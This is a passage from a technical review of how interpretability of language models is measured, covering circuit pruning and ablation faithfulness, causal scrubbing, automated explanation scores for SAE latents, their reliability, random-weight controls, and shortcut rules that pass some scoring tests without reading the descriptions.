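Part of the problem may come from layer normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Pruning removes many contributions to the stream and makes it smaller, so the final normalization magnifies whatever is left. A few nodes that each push the output slightly toward the right answer can then seem to produce it on their own. When the researcher prevented this by freezing the scaling factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger at the same loss. Freezing helped the larger model's circuits handle same-gender prompts but made the smaller model's circuits worse, so it isn't a complete fix. Some of this difference may be due to luck, because the researcher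 tuned the pruning settings only once for each case.

These failures count less directly against the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who used mean ablation, because the replication mostly used zero ablation. The researcher who ran the replication had switched to zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. In the Tracr model, however, zero ablation gave a larger circuit than resampling did, so no fixed correction can convert circuit sizes from one ablation method to another. Gao and colleagues' account of the bracket circuit also correctly predicted new mistakes by the full model, and the replication doesn't address that evidence.

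The researcher blamed the pruning method and drew no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. Sparse training may well make models easier to understand, but nobody can tell how much of the 16-fold gap is real until someone measures both kinds of model with a more faithful pruning method. Treating a small circuit as the goal in itself makes misleading circuits more likely.

### Whether a task has a circuit of its own

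Calling a faithful circuit the circuit for a task also assumes that the model uses the same parts on most examples of the task and different parts for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity. They measured both in five ordinary language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, logic and science questions.

For each example, they estimated the importance of every part and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual neurons. With one of their two ways of estimating importance, the results were:

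| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of the larger units were stable but almost interchangeable between tasks, while those made of neurons were specific to their tasks but changed from one example to the next. SAE latents, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

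The shared parts may be real general-purpose machinery, in which case we can learn something about the model from the overlap. The overlap is still a problem for a score that adds up or averages circuit sizes over many tasks, because the score would count the same machinery repeatedly. Gao and colleagues count small units, so consistency is a bigger concern for their method. Their program learns one mask for all the prompts in a task, so it can't be used to check whether different prompts use different parts. Li and Subramani didn't test sparse models, which might do better.

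The two ways of estimating importance also picked out different parts of the model. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for two different tasks.

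Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that the rule for breaking ties between attention heads can determine whether two models appear to share a circuit. They trained transformers to choose the next step in short logic proofs, with 0% to 90% of the weights fixed at zero. When they compared the ten top-ranked heads in a dense model and a 75% sparse one, the overlap was 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties by taking whichever head came first in its list. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028.

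The size of a circuit was more reliable than which nodes it contained. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the fraction of nodes in their circuits, and the order stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. The order changed when they raised the permitted task loss from 0.04 to 0.08. A ranking by size can therefore be repeatable even when the nodes differ between extractions, but researchers should check it at several target losses.

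### Testing single weights in the full model

Studying weights individually avoids some of these problems because there is no circuit to extract. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim) examines when each weight matters across a sample of text like the model's training data, without choosing a task first. The method sets one weight to zero, leaves the rest of the model intact and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and proposes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, each written as a Python function. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is `import` or `from`.

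To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_normal) / (L_removed − L_normal)

The three L terms are the losses with the weight restored only where the rule applies, with the model unaltered, and with the weight removed everywhere. The inverse is the same calculation with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8.

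The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of all positions, which excludes rules that are nearly always true. They then tried the same rules on new text. They tested Gao and colleagues' model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
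|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled. As the test became stricter, the advantage of the replication's sparse model over its dense counterpart grew from less than twofold to more than sixfold, which strengthens the case for sparse training. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points but left the four models in the same order.

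Even so, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the strict test. The rules rarely cover more than two or three neighbouring tokens, so a weight that responds to something broader, such as whether the text is about a person, would fail even if its role were simple. A rule also describes when a weight matters without explaining what it computes. Finally, the test suits models whose individual weights have noticeable effects. Few weights in the dense models did, so part of the gap between sparse and dense models may exist only because a single weight is the wrong unit for understanding dense models.

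### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests the choice of parts, but not the explanation of what each part does, such as "this node detects questions". In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test the explanation too.

Researchers write their explanation as a diagram of steps and match each step to a part of the network. A program then replaces each part's activity with its activity on another input, wherever the explanation implies that this should not hurt the model's performance. For example, if the explanation is that a part only detects whether the first number in the input is above 3, its activity should be interchangeable between an input that starts with 5 and one that starts with 8. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the program uses their activity on a random input. It makes these swaps together, working back from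 the output, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

Redwood Research preferred swapping over zero or mean ablation because saying that a part doesn't matter usually means that it carries no relevant information. This is a weaker claim than that the model would work equally well without it. Zero and mean ablation can also put the rest of the network into a state it never reaches in normal use.

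In this test, explanations that had seemed sound recovered only part of the model's performance. For a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance, an explanation in terms of three attention heads recovered 72% of performance once all its details were included. Less detailed versions recovered 84% and 88%. The standard account of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence seen earlier in the text, recovered only 35%. It recovered 86% after the researchers let information flow along several more paths, but this made the explanation more complicated.

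An explanation can pass causal scrubbing and still be wrong. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part detects. An explanation that leaves out parts working against the right answer may also score too well. Compute is another obstacle, because the full version treats every path through the network separately and, as Miller and colleagues point out, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

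Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that few people had built on it, partly because it is awkward to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, and he thought they were bad. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy size. He recommended judging interpretability methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another researcher replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several small models, including ones that do modular arithmetic. If Shlegeris is right, a strict faithfulness requirement would leave few large models on a tradeoff curve.

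### Random and worst-case ablations

Pruning usually ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so errors can cancel. For example, one part might raise the right answer's logit by 2 while another lowers it by 2. Ablating both leaves that logit unchanged, so pruning can drop them even though ablating either one alone would change the output. A stricter rule requires that ablating any combination of the excluded parts, fully or partly, has little effect on the output.

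The parts here are components of the model's weights. There are too many combinations of them to try them all, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) draws combinations at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also use an adversary, an optimizer that looks for the most damaging combinations. They compared the results on a sentence that begins "The princess lost", where their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

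| Circuit | All excluded parts ablated | Random combinations | Worst combination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts suggest a neat explanation, in which some carry the information that a princess is female and others detect that a pronoun is likely to follow "lost". They also pass the random test comfortably, so testing random combinations didn't expose the problem here. The model does use these six parts, but they leave out most of the machinery that the adversary could disrupt. Bushnaq and colleagues think this casts some doubt on the subnetworks that most other methods have found.

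The 25-fold increase comes from one prompt in a dense model, so it can't be used to rescale Gao and colleagues' circuit sizes. A tradeoff curve depends on whether the increase is the same for sparse and dense models. The advantage of sparse models is larger than 16-fold if dense circuits grow by a larger factor under the stricter test, and smaller if sparse circuits do.

The adversary adds a search within the search, which takes more compute, and the evaluator has to decide how strong to make the adversary. Across the whole decomposition, the KL divergence between the ablated and original models' predictions (zero when they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of the adversary's search and 40.2 after 320. A strong enough adversary can exploit random noise in parts that the model isn't really using, so complete robustness isn't the right target. Bushnaq and colleagues have no settled answer,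 but they suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people are likely to make in practice.

### Reporting size and faithfulness together

An evaluator who wants to put circuit sizes on a tradeoff curve could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before pruning, fix the tasks, the target losses, the unit of counting, the six ablation choices and the rule for breaking ties. Publish them, and use the same ones for every model.
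2. Prune each model from several random starting points and report the range of sizes. Repeat this with another replacement value and with layer normalization frozen, and report whether the models keep their order.
3. Compare each circuit with the full model, using logit difference recovered. Give the average and the spread across prompts, and include new prompts on which a shortcut would fail.
4. Ablate the circuit from the full model, and compare the damage with that from a matched random set and from other tasks' circuits.
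5. Run the same search on a nonsense task and on a model with random weights. A circuit is evidence about the model only if it is clearly smaller than the ones found there.
6. Let an adversary choose ablations outside the circuit for a fixed number of steps. If the circuit fails, enlarge it until it passes and plot the larger size. If no circuit much smaller than the model passes, report that instead of a size.

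## Scoring a model by how well its features can be explained

A circuit score covers only the tasks that someone has thought to test. An explanation score starts from the model's features, so it could in principle cover everything the model represents. Researchers take a sample of features and have a language model, the explainer, describe each one. Another language model, the judge, uses each description to predict where the feature is active in new text. The average accuracy of those predictions is the score of the model being studied.

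*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, using GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL and to judge the explanations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to SAE latents and gave the judge tasks that need less compute.

### From features to descriptions

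The first choice is which features to describe. Paulo and colleagues found that latents from SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B scored much higher than neurons, and that SAEs with more latents scored higher. The same model can therefore score low if its neurons are described and high if the latents of a large SAE are described instead.

The next step is to run text through the model and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, 1% were never active and 15% were active no more than 200 times. Nobody can describe a feature that is never active, so the choice of text affects which features enter the average.

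The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each latent, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. Its description depended on which excerpts it received. For one latent, the excerpts with the highest activity led to a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A sample across all levels of activity led to a description that also covered words like "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy on one test rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a latent about food, the wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

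A low score can also be caused by the explainer rather than the model. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) scored descriptions of a different kind of unit, the "experts" in gpt-oss-20b, which are subnetworks that each process only some of the tokens. For this same model, descriptions based on which tokens went to each expert scored 0.30, while descriptions based on SAE latents scored 0.49.

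### Simulation

In the original test, simulation, the judge reads a description and an excerpt and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activity a and the predicted activity p:

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(p_i − p̄) / √[Σ(a_i − ā)² × Σ(p_i − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the true activity, and 0 is chance. A negative score means the predictions tend to move in the opposite direction from the true activity.

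Suppose a feature's true activity on five tokens is 0, 0, 8, 0, 2, and the judge predicts 0, 1, 7, 0, 0. The averages are 2 and 1.6. Subtracting each average from its own list leaves −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 for the true activity and −1.6, −0.6, 5.4, −1.6, −1.6 for the prediction. Multiplying these in pairs and adding the results gives 3.2 + 1.2 + 32.4 + 3.2 + 0 = 40. The squares of the differences add up to 48 for the true activity and 37.2 for the prediction, so the score is 40 / √(48 × 37.2), or about 0.95.

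The score is high even though the prediction missed one of the two active tokens. Large values dominate a correlation, so a description can score well by accounting for little more than a feature's strongest activity.

OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. The method also worked less well on larger models. On a tradeoff curve, this would look like interpretability falling as capability rises, but the drop may be partly due to the explainer's limitations. More capable explainers got higher average scores, and GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than people's.

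Researchers usually run simulation on a mix of random excerpts and the excerpts where the feature is most active. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes the common practice of using only the most active excerpts, because it measures recall (how much of the feature's activity fits the description) but not precision (how often the feature is active when the text fits the description). *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked both for GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and found high error rates even among the descriptions with the highest confidence. Those neurons also had little or no causal effect on how the model used the described concepts.

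### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Simulation is expensive because the judge must predict a number for every token. With Llama 70B as the judge and 100 excerpts per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimated that simulation costs $3,600 per 100,000 features if the judge makes all its predictions at once, and $18,700 if it makes them one by one. Their yes-or-no tests cost $588 (detection) and $676 (fuzzing) for the same number of features. EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, estimated that its pipeline would cost $1,300 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

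A yes-or-no answer also suits latents because they are zero nearly all the time, and whether a latent is active matters more than exactly how active it is.

| Test | The judge's task | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's activity on each token | Correlation | 0 |
| Detection | Decide whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt | Balanced accuracy | 0.5 |
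| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the description | Balanced accuracy | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rate how clearly an excerpt fits the description | Average precision | Roughly the share of excerpts that fit |

For detection, the score is

½ × (share of active excerpts judged active + share of inactive excerpts judged inactive).

If the judge gets 8 out of 10 active excerpts and 7 out of 10 inactive ones right, the score is 0.75. A judge that always answers yes gets 0.5. When the judge gives only yes-or-no answers, this score is the same as the area under the ROC curve, which some papers report instead. When Paulo and colleagues gave the judge randomly chosen descriptions, the median score was 0.51.

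A description can get a good detection score and still produce many false alarms on ordinary text, because the test contains a much higher proportion of active excerpts. Suppose a judge using the description correctly classifies 90% of active excerpts and 90% of inactive ones, for a score of 0.9. Most of the latents Paulo and colleagues studied were active in less than 0.1% of their data. In 100,000 ordinary excerpts, a latent that is active in 0.1% of them would be active in 100. The judge would flag 90 of those, along with 9,990 inactive excerpts, so less than 1% of the excerpts it flagged would be active.

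Random inactive excerpts also make the test too easy. A latent might respond to the word "bank" only when it means a financial institution. Few random excerpts contain the word, so the description "the word 'bank'" would score almost as well as the right one. Paulo and colleagues suggest using excerpts from similar latents to test whether a description distinguishes between them.

Fuzzing uses the same formula, but some excerpts have the right tokens marked and others have the wrong ones. Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation, while detection's was 0.44. One latent was active on verbs such as "is" in certain sentences. Its description, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing because it identified the right kind of word, but 0.43 on detection because it was too vague about which sentences. Another latent's description,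 about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Seeing that marked text belongs to a web address is easy, but predicting which part of the address the latent responds to is much harder.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, introduced purity to measure whether a feature's strong activity is exclusive to the concept in its description. The judge rates each excerpt 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present, and the researchers discard the 1s. They then sort the remaining excerpts by the feature's activity and calculate

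purity = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) × p_j.

At each cut-off j, p_j is the share of excerpts above it that contain the concept, and r_j is the share of all the concept's excerpts that are above it. Suppose four excerpts are ranked from highest to lowest activity, and the first and third contain the concept. The first contributes 0.5 × 1 and the third contributes 0.5 × 2/3, so the purity is about 0.83.

Unlike the other tests, purity has no fixed chance level. If the excerpts are in random order, its expected value is close to the share of excerpts that contain the concept, and somewhat higher in small samples. With 10 concept excerpts out of 20, the expected value is about 0.57. A description that fits every excerpt, such as "text", would get a perfect 1. Purity scores are therefore hard to compare unless researchers also report how many excerpts fitted each description.

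Purity can still reveal problems that simulation misses. Puri and colleagues found that many descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% by simulation score had slightly worse purity than the features as a whole. The explainer had learned from descriptions chosen for their simulation scores, which may be why it did badly on purity.

### Agreement with human raters

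All four tests rely on a language model's judgment, so it helps to check that judgment against people's. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against a total of 700 excerpts, with at least five excerpts per description. The four-point scale ran from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activity. They then compared each description's average human rating with its automated score. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely the two rankings agree, was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

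These are fairly good correlations, but 81 descriptions are too few to establish which test is best. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.42 to 0.72 for detection. Scores from two other tests in the study correlated much less with human judgments. One test measured how much a description helped a language model predict the text (0.34), and the other compared numerical representations of the description and the text (0.32).

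To test cheaper judges for purity, Puri and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o rather than with people. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on 93% of the excerpts that GPT-4o rated as having no trace of the concept, and on 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it. It matched only 45% of GPT-4o's "partly present" ratings, which matters less because purity excludes them.

The human ratings validate the judging step, so people will probably agree that a high-scoring description fits the feature's activity. The ratings don't validate the average score as a measure of the whole model, because the raters looked at features one at a time and never had to explain or predict what the model did. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences, and "active on full stops" would score well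 in either case. A model could have thousands of features like this, all accurately described, and still combine them in ways that nobody understands. Finding out whether a high score reflects anything the model has learned also takes further controls, such as models with random weights.

### How much the score depends on the pipeline

The largest test of reliability so far is from July 2026. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran all four tests on SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, which have 160 million and 8 billion parameters. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and changed one thing at a time:

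- The text source was the Pile (the mixed collection on which the SAEs had trained), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
- For the random draw, they took 10 excerpts from the 100 where each feature was most active, and did this five times.
- The explainer was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini, with Gemini Flash as the judge throughout.
- For the wording, they scored each description and three paraphrases of it.
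- The SAE architecture was standard, BatchTopK or Matryoshka. A standard SAE becomes sparse through a training penalty on activity, while BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents active. Matryoshka uses the same rule as BatchTopK but arranges its latents in nested groups.

They then estimated what percentage of the variance in the scores came from each of these. Each cell gives the percentage for Pythia, then for Apertus.

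| Test | Text source | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four pipeline choices together account for at least 85% of the variance in every row, and SAE architecture for at most 15%. If one paper reports a higher score for its new SAE than another paper reported for an older design, the difference may well come from the text or the excerpts. The percentages in the paper's main text differ slightly from those in its table (59% instead of 50% for draw in simulation on Pythia), but the conclusion is the same. The shares add up to about 100%, so they leave out real differences between features and show only the relative sizes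 of these five sources.

The figures for draw need some caution. Over the five draws, the average simulation score was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Chance alone shouldn't move averages over more than 150 features this much, or make the scores of two unrelated models rise and fall together. Average purity also changed in nearly the same way across draws in both models. Something specific to each draw and shared by both models, such as how the program arranged the excerpts, seems a more likely cause than sampling noise. The main finding doesn't depend on this, because the text source alone outweighs SAE architecture in every row.

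In their published prompt, van der Ben and colleagues ask the judge for one number per text, not one per token, so their simulation results may not apply to the original test.

The average scores from the architecture experiment are more worrying for a tradeoff curve, because they show what happens when someone uses these tests to compare language models:

| SAE architecture | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
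|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.508 | 0.657 | 0.700 |
| Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.619 |
| Standard | 0.756 | 0.637 | 0.658 | 0.618 |

With BatchTopK SAEs, Pythia scores as more interpretable under simulation, and Apertus does under detection. With Matryoshka SAEs, both rankings reverse. The comparison isn't clean, since the SAEs for the two models differ in size and training, and van der Ben and colleagues didn't set out to rank the models. But anyone who plotted these two models would have to make similar choices of SAE and scoring method, and those choices could make either model appear more interpretable.

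### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Average scores are often steadier than the scores of individual features. Take three invented features and two runs of the same test:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The average is 0.7 both times, but the best feature in one run is the worst in the other. The intraclass correlation (ICC) picks this up. It is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

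ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features measures how much one feature's scores vary over repeated runs. If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within them is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC of 0.75 or above is good and one below 0.5 is poor. An estimated ICC can fall below zero when repeated scores for the same feature agree no better than scores for different features, as in the table above.

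The ICCs that van der Ben and colleagues found were as follows, again for Pythia and then Apertus:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text source | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

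Some disagreement between text sources is legitimate, because a feature may have a clear role in computer code and none in Wikipedia articles. This doesn't justify disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped between different draws about as much as two sets of ten chosen at random.

The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, although the ICC was only 0.18. An average of more than 200 noisy scores will usually be stable, so its stability is weak evidence that the test measures anything lasting about the features. The descriptions didn't cause the noise. For one feature, the explainer wrote nearly the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, while the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that descriptions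 stay similar therefore can't replace repeating the test.

Part of the unreliability probably comes from small samples. Detection used 10 active and 10 inactive excerpts per feature, so one extra mistake changed the score by 0.05, about as much as the standard deviation between features in the draw experiment. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each when they compared settings, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) used 50 of each. Larger samples might also explain why fuzzing agreed best with human raters in Paulo and colleagues' study but was so unreliable in the other. In classical measurement theory, a test with a reliability of 0.35 can't be expected to have a correlation above √0.35, or about 0.59, with any other measure. Fuzzing's correlation of 0.69 with human ratings therefore suggests that it was more reliable in Paulo and colleagues' setup.

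Each model is a single point on a tradeoff curve, so the average score of its features matters more than how they rank. Random errors in individual feature scores largely cancel out in the average. But the text source, the SAE and the explainer can shift all of a model's feature scores together, and averaging over more features doesn't remove that shift.

### What to fix, repeat and report

Anyone comparing language models by explanation score should fix every setting before scoring any model. The settings include the text, the number of excerpts and how to choose them, the prompts, the explainer, the judge, the SAE training recipe, and how to handle rarely active features. The rule for rarely active features is easy to overlook, but in the Apertus experiments, requiring 10 active excerpts per feature would have cut the sample by about half.

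The sample should include enough features to detect the differences between models that matter. The detection scores of Paulo and colleagues imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.16 between features. With that standard deviation, 250 features give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.02 for one model's average, so a gap of 0.01 between two models would be weak evidence of a real difference. Using at least 100 active and 100 inactive excerpts per feature would make individual scores less coarse, and some of the inactive excerpts should resemble the active ones.

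Fixed settings make a comparison fair, but the result may hold only for those settings. An evaluator should repeat the whole comparison with several draws, a second text source, a second explainer and a second type of SAE, and check whether the models rank in the same order each time. Paraphrases are a lower priority for simulation and detection because they hardly change those scores. They do change fuzzing scores, so fuzzing shouldn't be the only test.

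Van der Ben and colleagues propose that repeated runs should, as a minimum, reach an ICC of 0.5 and show at least twice the overlap between top-ranked features expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the text source, the excerpts, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. The judge belongs on that list too, since Paulo and colleagues found that smaller judges gave lower scores. For a tradeoff curve, the most useful addition is each model's score under every setting, because a single average would hide any change in how the models rank.

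## Control tests for explanation scores

An explanation score can be stable under every setting and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a model's latents average 0.85 on fuzzing, where a judge decides whether marked tokens fit a description. The model may have learned concepts that people recognize, but a network that has learned nothing might also score 0.85, and a judge might produce the same score without seeing the descriptions. Even if researchers rule out both possibilities, the latents may have little influence on the model's output.

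### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used random networks as null models. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions:

| Version | What differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Fully randomized | Random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix |
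| Randomized except embeddings | As above, but the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers keep their trained values |
| Step 0 | The weights are those the model had before training |
| Noise input | The weights are the trained ones, but fresh random numbers stand in for each token every time it occurs |

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 sampled latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were scored mainly with fuzzing. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. On the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise-input version scored near chance.

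The noise-input result shows that the test doesn't give high scores to everything. It also suggests that the random networks' scores come from representing the same word the same way each time, which the noise-input version doesn't do even though it has trained weights. Many latents in the random networks just detected a particular word, such as "small" or "tasks", which makes them easy to describe.

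Heap and colleagues consider a reply on behalf of SAEs, which is that these latents reflect real structure in the text. Most concepts are absent from most passages, so we can think of a token's starting list of numbers, x, as a mixture of a few active ingredients, z:

x = Dz, so Wx = (WD)z.

Multiplying by a random weight matrix W changes how the input's underlying features are combined but keeps the same features, and an SAE may be able to recover them. In small experiments, random networks even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving the input's structure or adding structure explains more of their main result.

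If the reply is right, the descriptions of a random network's latents can be accurate, and the SAE has worked as intended. But we still can't use the score to measure how well people understand what a model has learned. On a tradeoff curve, a random network would have a very high loss and an interpretability score close to that of a trained model.

The scores became worse at separating trained from random networks as the models grew, and larger models are the ones people most want to understand. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear separation in one-layer transformers.

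Scores also rose with model size in every version except the noise-input one. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because the larger models had larger SAEs, whose latents were more specific. Someone who plotted the raw scores would conclude that larger Pythia models are more interpretable, and would get the same trend from networks that had learned nothing. Subtracting the random network's score could reverse the ranking, as in this invented example:

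| Model | Trained | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Large | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The difference isn't a good interpretability score on its own either. If training replaces simple word detectors with broader concepts that are just as easy to describe, the difference will be close to zero even though people can now learn much more from the descriptions.

Random controls can also identify scores worth keeping. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one on CLIP, a model that links images and text. Three scores were much lower for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, but a fourth was higher.

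### Word detectors and broader concepts

To distinguish word detectors from more abstract latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. They took the excerpts where the latent was most active and calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ p_t log p_t,

where p_t is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token t. With base-2 logarithms, a latent that is active only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

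In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. It was generally lower in the random networks and didn't rise in this way. The noise-input version had high entropy throughout because its latents were active on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone doesn't show that latents are abstract.

A high explanation score is more informative when the latent also has high entropy, meaning that it is active on a wide variety of tokens. In the random versions of the largest model, latents active on a wider variety of tokens generally had worse descriptions, but the trained model also had latents that were active on many tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. An evaluator could therefore report the share of latents that pass a threshold on each measure.

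Entropy is still a crude measure of abstractness. A latent for "run", "runs" and "running" has higher entropy than one for "run" alone, but it is hardly more abstract. A latent that is active on only one sense of a single word has zero entropy, even though it depends on the meaning of the whole sentence.

### Passing the test without the description

Random networks test whether a high score reflects training, but not whether the judge needs the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that could pass the scoring tests without the description.

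The clearest case was on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features and their scores. For each GPT-2 small latent Chen studied there, a fuzzing run typically has 20 active excerpts and 5 inactive ones. The active excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the latent's activity peaks on the central, ninth token. The program marks all tokens with at least 30% of the peak activity, so it nearly always marks the centre. In inactive excerpts, it marks random positions but restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places and almost never on the centre.

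This means anyone can do well by answering yes whenever the ninth token has a mark. Over 500 latents, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions. Counting the marks works almost as well, because inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

| Test items | Rule that ignores the description | Rule's score | Language model's score |
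|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Is the centre token marked? | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 small | How many marks are there? | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | How many marks are there? | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL | Is this one of the first five excerpts? | 0.227 | 0.160 |

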